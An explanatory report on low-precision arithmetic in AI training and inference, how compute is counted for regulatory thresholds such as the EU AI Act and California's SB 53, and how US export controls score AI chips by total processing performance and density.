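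The longer sum takes up a good deal of the circuit. With whole numbers, designers can keep the sum exact. *FP8 versus INT8 for efficient deep learning inference* (2023) allows 15 bits for the product of two INT8 numbers and 12 more for adding up 4,096 products, or 27 bits in all. An exact sum of E4M3 products would need 37 bits. The same paper estimates that an E4M3 multiply-accumulate unit needs 53% more gates than an INT8 one if it adds in 16-bit floating point, and 183% more if it adds in FP32. *Learning from Students* (2024) finds that at low precision the adder and its register can be larger than the multiplier.

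Floating-point sums also depend on the order of the additions, so two chips can get slightly different results from the same multiplication, which complicates auditing.

### Training at 16 and 8 bits

Researchers judge a training run by its loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token. The loss gap is how much higher the loss is in a low-precision run than in a run that uses more bits per number, usually given as a percentage.

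Mixed-precision training, which spread from about 2017, multiplies in 16 bits but keeps a master copy of the weights in FP32, because a typical update is small enough to be lost in rounding. If a weight is 1 and the update is 0.001, BF16 rounds the result back to 1, and the weight never changes. FP16 also turns error signals below about 10^−8 into zeros. Programmers work around this by multiplying the loss by a large constant and dividing it out later, which is rarely necessary with BF16. Wang and Kanwar report that BF16 sped up Google's reference models by 4% to 47%, with an average of 14%, far less than the eightfold difference in multiplier size.

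Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, tried to predict how much lower precision would degrade a model. They proposed that training in fewer bits has the same effect as removing some of the model's weights, so a developer could compensate by making the model larger. They suggested that a larger model at lower precision might be the best use of a fixed amount of computing. *Scaling Laws for Floating Point Quantization Training* (2025) found that their law's predictions differed greatly from actual results with short floating-point formats, and replaced the single bit count with separate terms for exponent, mantissa and block size.

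At 8 bits, the loss gap was small. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model, which has 671 billion weights, mostly in FP8 on 14.8 trillion tokens. In trials with smaller models, it reported a gap to BF16 of less than 0.25%. Using block-scaled FP8, Chen and colleagues got gaps of 0.15% for a model with 1 billion weights trained on 100 billion tokens and 0.11% for one with 3 billion weights trained on 200 billion tokens.

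### Training at 4 bits

Training with 4-bit numbers usually fails unless the developer takes precautions. *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* describes the recipe that most later work builds on. Nvidia trained a model with 12 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens and compared it with the same model trained in FP8. The gap in loss stayed below 1% for most of the run and rose to slightly above 1.5% at the end. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, the 4-bit model scored 62.58% and the FP8 model 62.62%. On coding, the 4-bit model scored about three points lower, which Nvidia suspects is partly noise.

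The recipe has four parts. The first is to keep about 15% of the linear layers in BF16, mostly those at the end of the network.

Stochastic rounding keeps small error signals from being lost. Ordinary rounding turns 0.1 into 0 every time, because the next FP4 value above 0 is 0.5. Stochastic rounding turns it into 0.5 in a fifth of cases and into 0 in the rest, so the average is still 0.1. Nvidia applies this only to the error signals. In a smaller test, using it on weights made training diverge: the loss rose sharply and did not recover.

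A Hadamard transform spreads out outliers by replacing a group of numbers with sums and differences of all of them. It turns 8, 0, 0, 0 into 4, 4, 4, 4, which is much easier to store in 4 bits. The program transforms both matrices so that the effect cancels out when the chip multiplies them.

In the last part, Nvidia gives each 16-by-16 square of weights one scaling factor. The forward pass reads weights by row and the backward pass reads them by column, so ordinary blocks would group and round them differently in each pass. The program would then compute corrections for a slightly different network from the one used in the forward pass.

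Several groups tested 4-bit training further in 2026. Nvidia used the recipe for its largest model so far, which has 550 billion weights and uses 55 billion of them for any one token (*Nemotron 3 Ultra*, 2026). *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues, 2026) combined the best parts of several recipes. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) compared versions of both 4-bit formats on one model. *Training an MoE LLM in MXFP4* (2026), by Wang, Wang and colleagues at AMD, simulated 4-bit arithmetic on chips that lack it.

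| Source | Weights | Tokens | Format | Loss gap | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* | 12 billion | 10 trillion | NVFP4 | just over 1.5% | FP8 |
| *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* | 8 billion | 1 trillion | NVFP4 | about 1.5% | BF16 |
| *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* | 8 billion | 1 trillion | MXFP4 | about 2.5% | BF16 |
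| *Nemotron 3 Ultra* | 550 billion | 20 trillion | NVFP4 | under 0.4% | short BF16 runs |
| Agrusa and colleagues | 8 billion | 1 trillion | NVFP4 | under 1.2% | BF16 |
| Agrusa and colleagues | 30 billion | 1 trillion | NVFP4 | under 0.81% | BF16 |
| *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* | 8 billion | 160 billion | NVFP4 | 1.34% | BF16 |
| *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* | 8 billion | 160 billion | MXFP4 | 2.11% | BF16 |
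| Wang and colleagues | 20 billion | 2 billion | MXFP4, simulated | 0.2% | BF16 |

The lowest figures are uncertain because the tests behind them were limited. Nvidia took copies of Nemotron 3 Ultra after 5, 10 and 16 trillion tokens, switched each to BF16 for 74 billion tokens and compared the loss, rather than training the model a second time in BF16. The copies started from weights that 4-bit training had produced, so the comparison could miss damage that a short period of BF16 training doesn't repair. Wang and colleagues' run covered only about 2 billion tokens, but Agrusa and colleagues found that weaker recipes often looked better at first and that the ranking didn't settle until well past 150 billion tokens.

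Still, larger models seem to cope better with FP4. *Rethinking Shrinkage Bias in LLM FP4 Pretraining* (2026) reports that the fitted gap between FP4 and BF16 narrows as training compute grows, but does not vanish. Software quality also matters, perhaps as much as the format. In *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining*, three other versions of NVFP4 ended with gaps of 2.2% to 2.9%, larger than MXFP4's.

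Closing a 1% gap in loss can take a lot of extra computing. In Nvidia's test with 8 billion weights, MXFP4 needed 36% more tokens to close a gap of about one percentage point with NVFP4. Wang and colleagues' best recipe needed 5% more steps than BF16 to reach a target loss, and the version without their final correction needed 20% more. This extra training bears on whether a training threshold should count a 4-bit operation as a whole one. Switching to BF16 late in training can close the gap with less extra computing, as Nvidia did for the last 18% of the 12-billion-weight run.

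Few of these sources report how much time 4-bit training saves. *Dory1.0-4B* (2026) reports an overall speedup of about 20% over BF16 for a small model trained on about 4.5 trillion tokens in NVFP4. A speedup of that size would result if the 4-bit multiplications ran four times as fast but had made up only 22% of the BF16 running time. Larger models spend more of their time on big matrix multiplications and should gain more, but a chip's peak 4-bit rate is a poor guide to its training speed.

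### Running finished models

Inference tolerates fewer bits than training. The weights no longer change, so there are no tiny updates or error signals to preserve, and a developer can take time to find good scale factors once and reuse them for every answer. By 2021, according to Venkataramani and colleagues, researchers had run networks on 4-bit whole numbers with negligible loss of accuracy, and on 2-bit ones with a loss of about 2%. Training had only just reached 8 bits by then.

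Nvidia's *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) compares 4-bit (NVFP4) and 16-bit (BF16) versions of a language model with 120 billion weights. Across 36 benchmarks, the 4-bit version kept a median of 99.62% of the 16-bit version's accuracy, though losses on individual benchmarks could be larger. On a test of interactive use, it produced 2.43 times as much text in the same time. Nvidia kept parts of the model at higher precision and trained the 4-bit version to imitate the original, so rounding every weight without these steps would probably reduce accuracy more.

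Kumar and colleagues warned that rounding a finished model does more damage the more data it was trained on, until additional data makes the rounded model worse. Developers now avoid some of this damage by letting the model adapt to rounding before they release it. For *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek rounded the weights of the model's experts to MXFP4 during the final stage of training. The program kept master weights in FP32, rounded them to FP4, and converted the rounded values to FP8 for the multiplication.

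A chip can run a 4-bit model without doing 4-bit arithmetic, because it can store weights in one format and multiply in another. *DeepSeek-V4-Flash on AMD gfx90a* (2026) describes an engineer running a model with FP4 expert weights on AMD's older MI250 accelerators, which have no 4-bit matrix units. Unpacking the weights during the run was one of the main things that slowed it down, but the chips still benefited from storing smaller weights. An official therefore can't conclude that a chip is unable to run 4-bit models just because its specification lists no 4-bit rate.

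### Where the saving ends

Even in "4-bit training", much of the model stays at higher precision. Nvidia's recipe leaves the embeddings (the tables that turn tokens into numbers), the output layer, the normalisation steps and the core of the attention mechanism in BF16 or FP32. Wang and colleagues also exclude the router, the small layer that chooses which experts process a token, because a slight rounding error there can send the token to a different expert. In the Nemotron 3 models, Nvidia keeps the output layers of one type of block at higher precision after finding that NVFP4 turned as many as 40% of their values into zeros (*NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025)).

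The final layers are the most sensitive. When Agrusa and colleagues put every linear layer of their 8-billion-weight model into NVFP4, training diverged after 300 billion tokens, even with their improved recipe. Nvidia says the final layers need more range and more digits than FP4 offers. But this may depend on the network's design. *Dory1.0-4B*, whose architecture keeps its internal values normalised, still trained on trillions of tokens without exempting its first or last layers from FP4.

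Low precision also saves much less memory in training than in inference. The training program keeps an FP32 master copy of each weight and, with the usual optimizer, two FP32 running averages. These take 12 bytes per weight, compared with about half a byte for the 4-bit copy.

Formats below 4 bits can represent very few values. A 3-bit number with a sign can have at most three positive values, and a 2-bit number has just one if it also includes zero and a matching negative. In Chen and colleagues' analysis of whole-number formats, each bit removed roughly doubles the rounding error. The block factors also take up a larger share of the storage. With NVFP4's blocks of 16, that share is 11% at 4 bits and would be 20% at 2 bits.

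Nvidia's Blackwell tensor cores don't support floating-point formats shorter than 4 bits, so developers who want smaller models compress only the stored weights. In *MXCode* (2026), the memory holds short indexes into a table of common weight patterns. The chip looks up the patterns and multiplies them in FP4. This saves memory but doesn't reduce the arithmetic. Smaller multipliers wouldn't free much chip area if, as *Learning from Students* assumes, the multiply-accumulate units together take up about 10% of an accelerator's area and the memory system 60%.

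## Measuring chips and training runs in operations

Regulators measure both chips and training runs in arithmetic operations, and the units are easy to mix up. A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as an addition or a multiplication, and the plural, FLOPs, is a total number of operations. FLOP/s, which engineers often write as FLOPS, is the number of floating-point operations per second. Makers of phone and laptop chips prefer TOPS (trillions of operations per second) because NPUs mostly multiply whole numbers, usually of 8 bits or fewer.

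### Peak rates

A chip's peak rate follows from its design:

peak rate = multiply-accumulate units × 2 × clock speed

The 2 is there because a multiply-accumulate counts as two operations. Nvidia's H100, which regulators and researchers still use as a yardstick, has 528 tensor cores. Each performs 512 multiply-accumulates per tick on 16-bit numbers, and the clock ticks 1.83 billion times a second:

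528 × 512 × 2 × 1.83 billion ≈ 989 trillion operations per second

On 8-bit numbers, each tensor core does twice as many operations per tick, which gives 1,979 trillion per second. Both figures assume that every multiplier is busy at every tick and that the clock stays at its top speed. Heavy matrix work can push a chip to its power limit, which makes it slow its clock, so even perfect software may fall short of the peak.

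Nvidia's datasheet for the H100 lists 1,979 trillion operations per second at 16 bits and 3,958 trillion at 8 bits, labelled "with sparsity". These figures are twice the dense rates, which leave out skipped multiplications. The tensor cores can skip half the multiplications if at least two of every four neighbouring weights are zero, and Nvidia counts the skipped ones as done. A developer has to force the network into this pattern, and large training runs rarely use it, so calculations should use the dense rate.

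The spread is wider on the Rubin GPU, for which Nvidia's product page lists these peaks:

| Number format | Peak rate (quadrillion operations per second) |
|---|---|
| NVFP4, counting skipped multiplications | 50 |
| NVFP4, dense | 35 |
| FP8 | 17.5 |
| BF16 | 4 |
| INT8 | 0.25 |
| FP64 | 0.033 |

A chip's quoted rate means little without the number format and the counting method. Rubin appears 25 times as fast as the H100 if its 50 petaFLOP/s figure is compared with the H100's dense 8-bit rate, but it is only about four times as fast when both are measured at dense BF16. Because Nvidia has cut back the integer circuits, Rubin's INT8 rate is only an eighth of the H100's, so a rule written in 8-bit integer TOPS would rank the newer chip far below the older one.

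### Why chips fall short of the peak

Multipliers can only work on numbers that have arrived from memory. The standard way to estimate the effect is the roofline model, which Williams, Waterman and Patterson (2009) introduced in *Roofline*:

attainable rate = the smaller of (peak rate) and (memory bandwidth × operations per byte)

Operations per byte is the amount of arithmetic a program does for each byte it moves between the chip and its main memory. A chip's attainable speed rises in proportion to this number until it reaches the chip's peak. The H100 has a peak of 989 trillion operations per second and reads its memory at 3.35 terabytes per second, so memory limits the speed of any program that does fewer than about 295 operations per byte (989 ÷ 3.35).

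Multiplying two large matrices falls well on the flat side, where arithmetic is the limit. With 8,192 rows and columns and 2 bytes per number, the two inputs and the result take up about 403 million bytes. The multiplication takes 2 × 8,192³, or about 1.1 trillion, operations, which is about 2,730 per byte. At 3.35 trillion bytes per second, memory could support more than nine times the chip's peak rate of operations. The chip needs at least 1.1 milliseconds to do the arithmetic and only 0.12 milliseconds to move the data.

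Generating text for a single user is the opposite case. A model with 30 billion weights in BF16 fills 60 of the H100's 80 gigabytes of memory. For each new token, the chip reads all 60 billion bytes and does one multiply-accumulate (two operations) per weight, or 60 billion operations. At one operation per byte, the attainable rate is 3.35 trillion operations per second, a third of 1% of the peak. Reading the weights takes 18 milliseconds and the arithmetic takes 0.06. The user therefore gets at most 56 tokens per second, and adding multipliers to the chip would not raise that limit.

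If the operator serves 100 users together, the chip does 100 multiply-accumulates with each weight it reads, and the ceiling rises to 335 trillion. The real gain is smaller because the chip must also read stored values for each conversation. Storing each weight in 4 bits cuts the reading to 15 billion bytes per token and raises the limit for one user to about 223 tokens per second, even if the chip unpacks the weights and multiplies in BF16.

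From the H100 to Rubin, the peak dense rate rose 18-fold, but memory bandwidth rose only 5.7-fold. A regulator who compared the two chips by peak rate alone would judge the difference fairly well for training but overestimate it for answering one user at a time.

### What real training runs achieve

Utilisation is the share of peak performance that a workload achieves. Developers mostly report model FLOPs utilisation, which counts only the operations that the network's mathematics requires. Chowdhery, Narang and colleagues (2022), in *PaLM*, reported 46.2% for a Google model with 540 billion weights on 6,144 TPUs. To save memory, the program discarded some intermediate results and recalculated them in the backward pass. Utilisation was 57.8% when this repeated work was counted.

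Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that training used 43% of the chips' peak computing throughput on 8,192 H100s, 41% on 16,384, and 38% on 16,384 when the training texts were very long. These figures exclude time when training was stopped. Over 54 days, 419 unexpected failures interrupted the run, but it was still training more than 90% of the time.

Utilisation tends to be lower at low precision because only the multiplications speed up. DeepSeek's technical report on V3, its 8-bit model of December 2024, gives the figures needed to estimate the effect. The model has 37 billion active weights, and pretraining on 14.8 trillion tokens took 2.66 million GPU-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 with slower links. At six operations per weight per token, each chip delivered about 343 trillion operations per second. That is 35% of the chip's 16-bit peak but only 17% of its 8-bit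 peak. Some of the shortfall probably comes from the slower links and the traffic between the model's experts.

The MLPerf benchmarks, run by the industry group MLCommons, avoid the problem by timing a training job. Each entrant trains the same network to the same quality, in any number format. In the November 2025 round, Nvidia completed the test based on Llama 3.1 405B in 10 minutes with 5,120 Blackwell GPUs and in just under 19 minutes with 2,560, using 4-bit arithmetic. Doubling the chips made training about 1.9 times as fast. Entrants tune their software heavily for these tests, and the job starts from a partly trained model, so the times show what a good team can achieve with the hardware but are a poor guide to how long a full training run takes.

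### From a rate to a total

The operations in a training run are the product of four numbers:

total = chips × time × peak rate × utilisation

The European Commission (2025) recommends this formula to developers who need to know whether the EU's AI Act covers their model. Take 10,000 H100s at 40% of their 16-bit peak, close to Meta's figure:

10,000 × 989 trillion × 0.4 ≈ 3.96 × 10^18 operations per second

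10^25 ÷ (3.96 × 10^18) ≈ 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days

So the cluster reaches the Act's threshold for systemic risk in a month. In FP8, with twice the peak rate and the same utilisation, it would take under 15 days. Equal utilisation is an optimistic assumption. At the rate DeepSeek's chips achieved, 10,000 of them would need 34 days, longer than the 16-bit run.

Newer hardware would reach the threshold much sooner. Ten thousand Rubin GPUs would perform 10^25 operations in about a week in BF16 at 40% utilisation. In 4-bit arithmetic they would need 40 hours, even at 20% utilisation.

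The Commission also accepts a method that ignores the hardware. A forward pass takes two operations per weight per token and the backward pass about four, so for a dense language model (one that uses all its weights for every token)

total ≈ 6 × weights × training tokens

For Llama 3.1, with 405 billion weights and 15.6 trillion tokens, this gives 3.8 × 10^25 operations. The hardware method gives 4.4 × 10^25, using the 30.8 million GPU-hours that Meta reports and about 400 trillion operations per second per chip. The hardware estimate is 17% higher.

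For mixture-of-experts models, the formula works only with the active weights. DeepSeek-V3 has 37 billion active weights, which gives 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the EU threshold. Using all 671 billion weights would give 6 × 10^25 and wrongly place the model far above the threshold.

### What the law counts

Deciding which computation to count towards a model is harder than the arithmetic. The most detailed guidance is in an annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025). The general rule is to include all computation that contributed to the model's capabilities, including pretraining and fine-tuning. Generating synthetic training data also counts, unless the data is public, and a developer who generates 100 samples and keeps the best 10 must count all 100. A model with 100 billion active weights uses 2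 × 10^24 operations to generate 10 trillion tokens of training text, so a new model trained on that text would be a fifth of the way to the threshold before its training began.

The annex leaves out safety testing, failed experiments and research that only informs the staff. It also leaves out repeated calculations, which account for the difference between Google's two figures for PaLM, so a developer who takes utilisation directly from hardware counters may overreport its computation. The exclusion for distillation, in which a developer trains a small model to imitate a large one, is the most open to abuse. The computation that went into the large model doesn't count towards the small one, although much of the small model's ability comes from it.

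Estimates need only be accurate to within 30%, so a developer's estimate of 8 × 10^24 operations is acceptable even if the true figure is 1.04 × 10^25.

These were the main thresholds in early December 2026:

| Law | Operations | Status | Does precision matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 10^23, if the model can generate language, images or video | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | No, all operations count equally |
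| EU AI Act, systemic risk | 10^25 | As above | No, all operations count equally |
| California, SB 53 | 10^26 | In force since January 2026 | No weighting; integer and floating-point operations both count |
| New York, RAISE Act | 10^26 | Due to take effect on 1 January 2027 | As in California |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | 10^26, together with other criteria | In force since January 2026 | No weighting |

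Only the EU has addressed precision directly. The European Commission tells developers to count all operations equally, "independently of floating-point precision". The American laws count "integer or floating-point operations", a phrase also used in the revoked Executive Order 14110. On a plain reading, they too count a 4-bit operation the same as a 16-bit one.

The lower EU threshold only helps to identify general-purpose models, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains, and brings lighter duties, mostly about documentation. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the rules tied to the higher one by evaluating models, restricting their market access and fining providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The EU's 2026 Digital Omnibus postponed other parts of the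 Act, but not the rules for general-purpose models, as the National Law Review notes.

California's law applies to any developer that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. Later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) count towards the total. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue have additional duties, such as publishing a safety framework.

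### Should a 4-bit operation count in full?

One reason to count low-precision operations at less than full value is that chips do them faster. A chip like Nvidia's GB200 does four 4-bit operations in the time it takes to do one 16-bit operation, so a threshold meant to measure the resources behind a model should count the two as about equal. The US export-control score for chips, TPP, already uses this weighting, and Kumar and colleagues' scaling law would also justify some discount.

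A training threshold is meant to identify capable models, and weighting operations by bit length would discount low-precision training far too much for that purpose. Training a given model on a given dataset takes the same number of operations in any format. Pretraining Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, with 55 billion active weights and 20 trillion tokens, took about 6.6 × 10^24 operations. If a 16-bit operation counted as one full unit, the model's 4-bit operations would count as only about 1.7 × 10^24, even though its measured loss was close to that of BF16. A developer could do 4 × 10^25 operations in 4-bit arithmetic without exceeding the EU threshold of 10^25.

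It would be fairer to base the weight on the extra training that low precision requires. AMD's simulated runs needed 5% to 20% more steps, which would make a 4-bit operation worth 0.83 to 0.95 of a 16-bit one, though a longer run could turn out worse. That correction would fall within the 30% error the Commission already allows.

Weighting would also take a lot of work to check. Because "4-bit" training mixes several formats, an auditor would need a record of the format of each multiplication, and developers would have a reason to report shorter formats than they used. Counting operations equally looks like the better rule for training runs, at least while 4-bit training works about as well as it does now.

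Precision can't be ignored when the evidence is about hardware, though. An inspector who knows that 10,000 Rubin GPUs trained a model for a month has to choose between a peak of 4 quadrillion operations per second per chip and one of 35 quadrillion, nearly a ninefold difference. Outside estimates of existing models' training compute also depend on the precision assumed. Vladimir Nesov, who writes about computing on the forum LessWrong, had estimated that the original training of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 series took 3 × 10^26 operations, assuming FP8 on about 50,000 H100s. In a reply to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, Nesov now guesses that Anthropic used BF16 and about half as many chips.

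For the same reason, rules about cluster capacity need to specify a precision. Reaching 10^20 operations per second takes about 2,900 Rubin GPUs in 4-bit arithmetic and 25,000 in BF16.

### Efficiency gains

The main objection to all these thresholds is that developers need fewer and fewer operations to reach the same capability, so the models trained with a fixed number of operations become more capable over time.

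*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, a famous image classifier, fell by a factor of 44 between 2012 and 2019, or a factor of about 1.7 a year. The fall seems to be faster for language models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combined 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. No single benchmark covers the whole period, because old ones become too easy and new ones start out too hard, so the paper fitted a statistical model that gives each AI system one capability score and each benchmark a difficulty. When the two are equal, the system is expected to answer half the questions correctly.

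They then related capability to training computation:

capability = k × log(operations) + b

Here k is the gain from more computation and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. Because models in the same Llama family share a training recipe, k can be estimated by comparing large and small models within a family. Doing this for three of Meta's Llama families gave an average of 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The computation needed for a fixed capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about 6, each year.

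At that pace, the compute needed falls tenfold in about 15 months. But the estimate is uncertain. The Llama 2 models alone imply a factor of 4 and the Llama 3.1 models a factor of 20, and the full range runs from 1 (no progress) to 50. The estimate of k rests on only three model families from one company, and Ho and colleagues are themselves somewhat suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result.

Anthropic has since provided more direct evidence. Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published on 4 December 2026, gives data on the company's models. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* reports that most Claude models released that year, including some that set new records, used fewer than 10^26 operations, counting reinforcement learning. Many used far fewer. A fuller account in Chinese, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), adds Kaplan's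 view that a developer might in future stay at the frontier without any single run above 10^26.

This is awkward for California and New York, whose thresholds are exactly 10^26 operations. California's law covers a developer once it has trained one model with that much compute, so Anthropic could be covered through its biggest model. But a developer must publish a report with a new frontier model only if that model itself passes the threshold, and by Kaplan's account, most of this year's Claude models would not.

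Part of the explanation is reinforcement learning, which can add a lot of ability to an existing model. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had practically the same loss after pretraining, yet scored 130, 133 and 140.5 on Anthropic's internal capability index. OpenAI called GPT-4.5 its largest model when it came out in early 2025. On the same index it scores 137, against 149 for o3, a model that reasons at length before answering. (Anthropic tested its own models in their best configurations and OpenAI's in their public ones, so comparisons between the companies are rough.)

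OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that laboratories agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss. Kaplan thinks loss has drawbacks of its own as a limit. It doesn't capture reinforcement learning, and a developer could make its loss look worse with almost no harm to its business, since customers never see it. A count of operations does better on both points because it includes reinforcement learning and is tied to chips and electricity that somebody has to pay for.

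### Replies to the objection

How well a threshold of 10^26 operations works depends on how much computation dangerous capabilities require. Nesov points out that the word "most" in Anthropic's statement leaves room for its strongest models to have used more than 10^26. Nesov, an outsider, guesses that Claude Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 operations and that the methods developed since then are about three times as efficient. If so, a rival with those methods would still need around 10^26 operations to match Fable 5, and more to match Fable 5.2. But the threshold would soon be too high to cover a model that matches Fable 5, because another year of progress at Ho and colleagues' rate would bring the computation required well below 10^26.

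It may also be harder for small developers to benefit from better algorithms. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) discusses innovations that help little or not at all in small training runs but a great deal in large ones. If many are like this, an estimate of algorithmic progress based on frontier models exaggerates how fast a group with few chips can catch up. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that the rate of progress may depend on scale but lack the data to test it. This is a reasonable answer to fears about small, unmonitored projects, but not to fears about a company like Anthropic, which trains at the scale where such innovations help.

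Legislators could also change the threshold. Since June 2026, Anthropic has urged lowering American thresholds to 10^25, according to 机器之心. With a sixfold gain each year, that would restore the present coverage for about 15 months. In Europe, the pressure is to raise the EU's threshold. In April, when tens of models were about to cross it, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) that experts and governments wanted an update but the Commission had not committed to one. The Commission's priorities for the year included a review of the threshold, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). Ansari cites a proposal to raise it to 10^26.

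One camp wants a threshold that always marks the same level of capability, and the other wants one that covers only the few most advanced developers. The first kind has to fall as algorithms improve, and it will cover more developers every year. The second has to rise as those developers' training runs grow. No fixed number can do both, and the AI Act has no formula for adjusting its threshold automatically. The Act does let the Commission designate a model trained with fewer than 10^25 operations as a systemic risk on other grounds, such as its capabilities, so the number is less decisive in the EU than in California.

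Kaplan argues that computing power is still perhaps the most important resource in AI research, even though the size of a single training run has become a poor measure of the result. Developers use it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. The EU's method excludes most experiments from the count, and no threshold for a single model covers all of a company's research. Limits on chips do affect that research, because every experiment needs hardware.

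## The performance score in US export controls

The Commerce Control List is BIS's catalogue of goods that may need a US export licence. Each entry has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN), and advanced AI chips come under ECCN 3A090. To find out whether a chip belongs there, an exporter calculates its total processing performance (TPP), which combines how fast the chip multiplies numbers with the length of those numbers in bits.

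### Calculating the score

The technical notes to 3A090 give the formula:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate in trillions of multiply-accumulates per second, summed over all its processing units. Doubling it gives the peak rate in trillions of operations per second. The bit length is that of the longer of the two numbers being multiplied. A chip that multiplies a 4-bit weight by an 8-bit input is doing an 8-bit operation, even if it adds up the products in a longer format.

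The exporter must use the dense rate. If a chip works at several precisions, the exporter calculates a score for each, and the highest one counts.

Nvidia's H200 is an H100 with larger and faster memory. Its dense 16-bit peak is 989 trillion operations per second, so its score is

989 × 16 ≈ 15,800

AMD's competing MI325X performs about 1,307 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a score of 1,307 × 16, or about 20,900. The Blackwell GPU in Nvidia's GB200 performs 2,500 trillion and scores 40,000.

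| Chip | Score at 16 bits | Score at 8 bits | Score at 4 bits | TPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H200 | 15,800 | 15,800 | no 4-bit mode | 15,800 |
| MI325X | 20,900 | 20,900 | no 4-bit mode | 20,900 |
| GPU in the GB200 | 40,000 | 40,000 | 40,000 | 40,000 |
| GPU in the GB300 | 40,000 | 40,000 | 60,000 | 60,000 |
| Rubin GPU | 64,000 | 140,000 | 140,000 | 140,000 |

In the first three rows, each halving of the bit length doubles the rate, so the score stays the same, which is the purpose of the weighting. Without it, a company could double a chip's rating by quoting its speed in a shorter format, and a rule based on 8-bit speed would miss a chip built for 16-bit work. The weighting also roughly matches the circuit area that each format needs.

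The pattern breaks when a designer favours one format. Nvidia enlarged the 4-bit circuits in the GB300, which raised its TPP by half without making it any faster at 8 or 16 bits. On Rubin, the 8-bit rate is more than four times the 16-bit rate. A Rubin has nearly nine times the TPP of an H200, but it is worth only about four H200s to a developer who trains in BF16. Google's first TPU, an older exception, scored 92 × 8 = 736 at 8 bits but only half that at 16 bits, because it ran 16-bit operations at a quarter of the speed.

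### Performance density

A limit on TPP alone would let a buyer assemble the same computing power from smaller chips. An H100 cut into eight equal parts would give eight chips with a TPP of about 1,980 each, well below the limit of 4,800 that BIS has used since 2022. In October 2023 BIS therefore added a second measure:

performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area

The applicable area is the total area, in square millimetres, of the chip's logic dies (single pieces of silicon) that use non-planar transistors, the three-dimensional kind found in all advanced processors. The H200's die measures 814 square millimetres, so its performance density is its score of 15,800 divided by 814, or about 19.4. Splitting the design into eight smaller chips would leave the density unchanged.

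Since October 2023, a data-centre chip has come under 3A090 if it meets any of these tests:

- TPP of at least 4,800
- TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6
- TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2

A designer can lower the density by spreading the same work over more silicon or by switching off some of the circuits, since the disabled area still counts. Both are expensive. A chip with a TPP of 2,400 would need more than 1,500 square millimetres of silicon to get below 1.6, nearly twice the largest die that current machines can print. Chips with a TPP below 1,600 are exempt from the density tests, so someone willing to use ten times as many chips could still avoid the tests.

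### Chips designed to fit the limits

BIS's first rule, in October 2022, applied only to chips that had both a score of at least 4,800, calculated much like today's TPP, and links to other chips with a total speed of at least 600 gigabytes per second. BIS reasoned that large training runs need many chips working together, so a chip with slow links should be less useful for them. Nvidia's A100, then its most widely used data-centre GPU, scored 4,992 and had a total link speed of exactly 600 gigabytes per second.

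Within weeks Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, an A100 with its links cut to 400 gigabytes per second. The H800 followed, with the H100's 16-bit and 8-bit speed but links of 400 gigabytes per second instead of 900. DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s. Its engineers set aside 20 of each chip's 132 multiprocessors to manage traffic between chips, so the limit on links probably slowed training somewhat, but V3 was still among the best models of its time. The limit evidently did little to stop a skilled team from training a large model.

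In October 2023 BIS dropped the link test and relied on TPP and performance density, which put both chips under control. Nvidia responded with the H20. It used the H100's design with most of the computing power disabled:

148 × 16 ≈ 2,370

2,370 ÷ 814 ≈ 2.9

The H20 was about 1% below the TPP limit of 2,400 and about 9% below the performance density limit of 3.2. The rule did not limit memory, and Nvidia gave the chip 96 gigabytes of HBM with a bandwidth of 4 terabytes per second, compared with 3.35 for the H100.

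The H20 had 15% of the H100's peak speed for training, but it was faster at answering a single user, when memory is the bottleneck in the roofline model. A model that fills 60 gigabytes can produce at most 67 tokens per second on an H20 and 56 on an H100. The H20 lost this advantage when it served many users together. It reached its peak speed at 37 operations per byte, against 295 for the H100, so computing power became its bottleneck after fewer extra requests. But an operator could make up for this by buying more H20s, and demand for inference was growing quickly as models began to reason at length before answering.

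In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell the H20 to China because of the chip's memory and link bandwidth. Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion in inventory and purchase commitments. Its next product for China, the RTX 6000D, used ordinary graphics memory with a bandwidth of 1,398 gigabytes per second, just below the new limit of 1,400.

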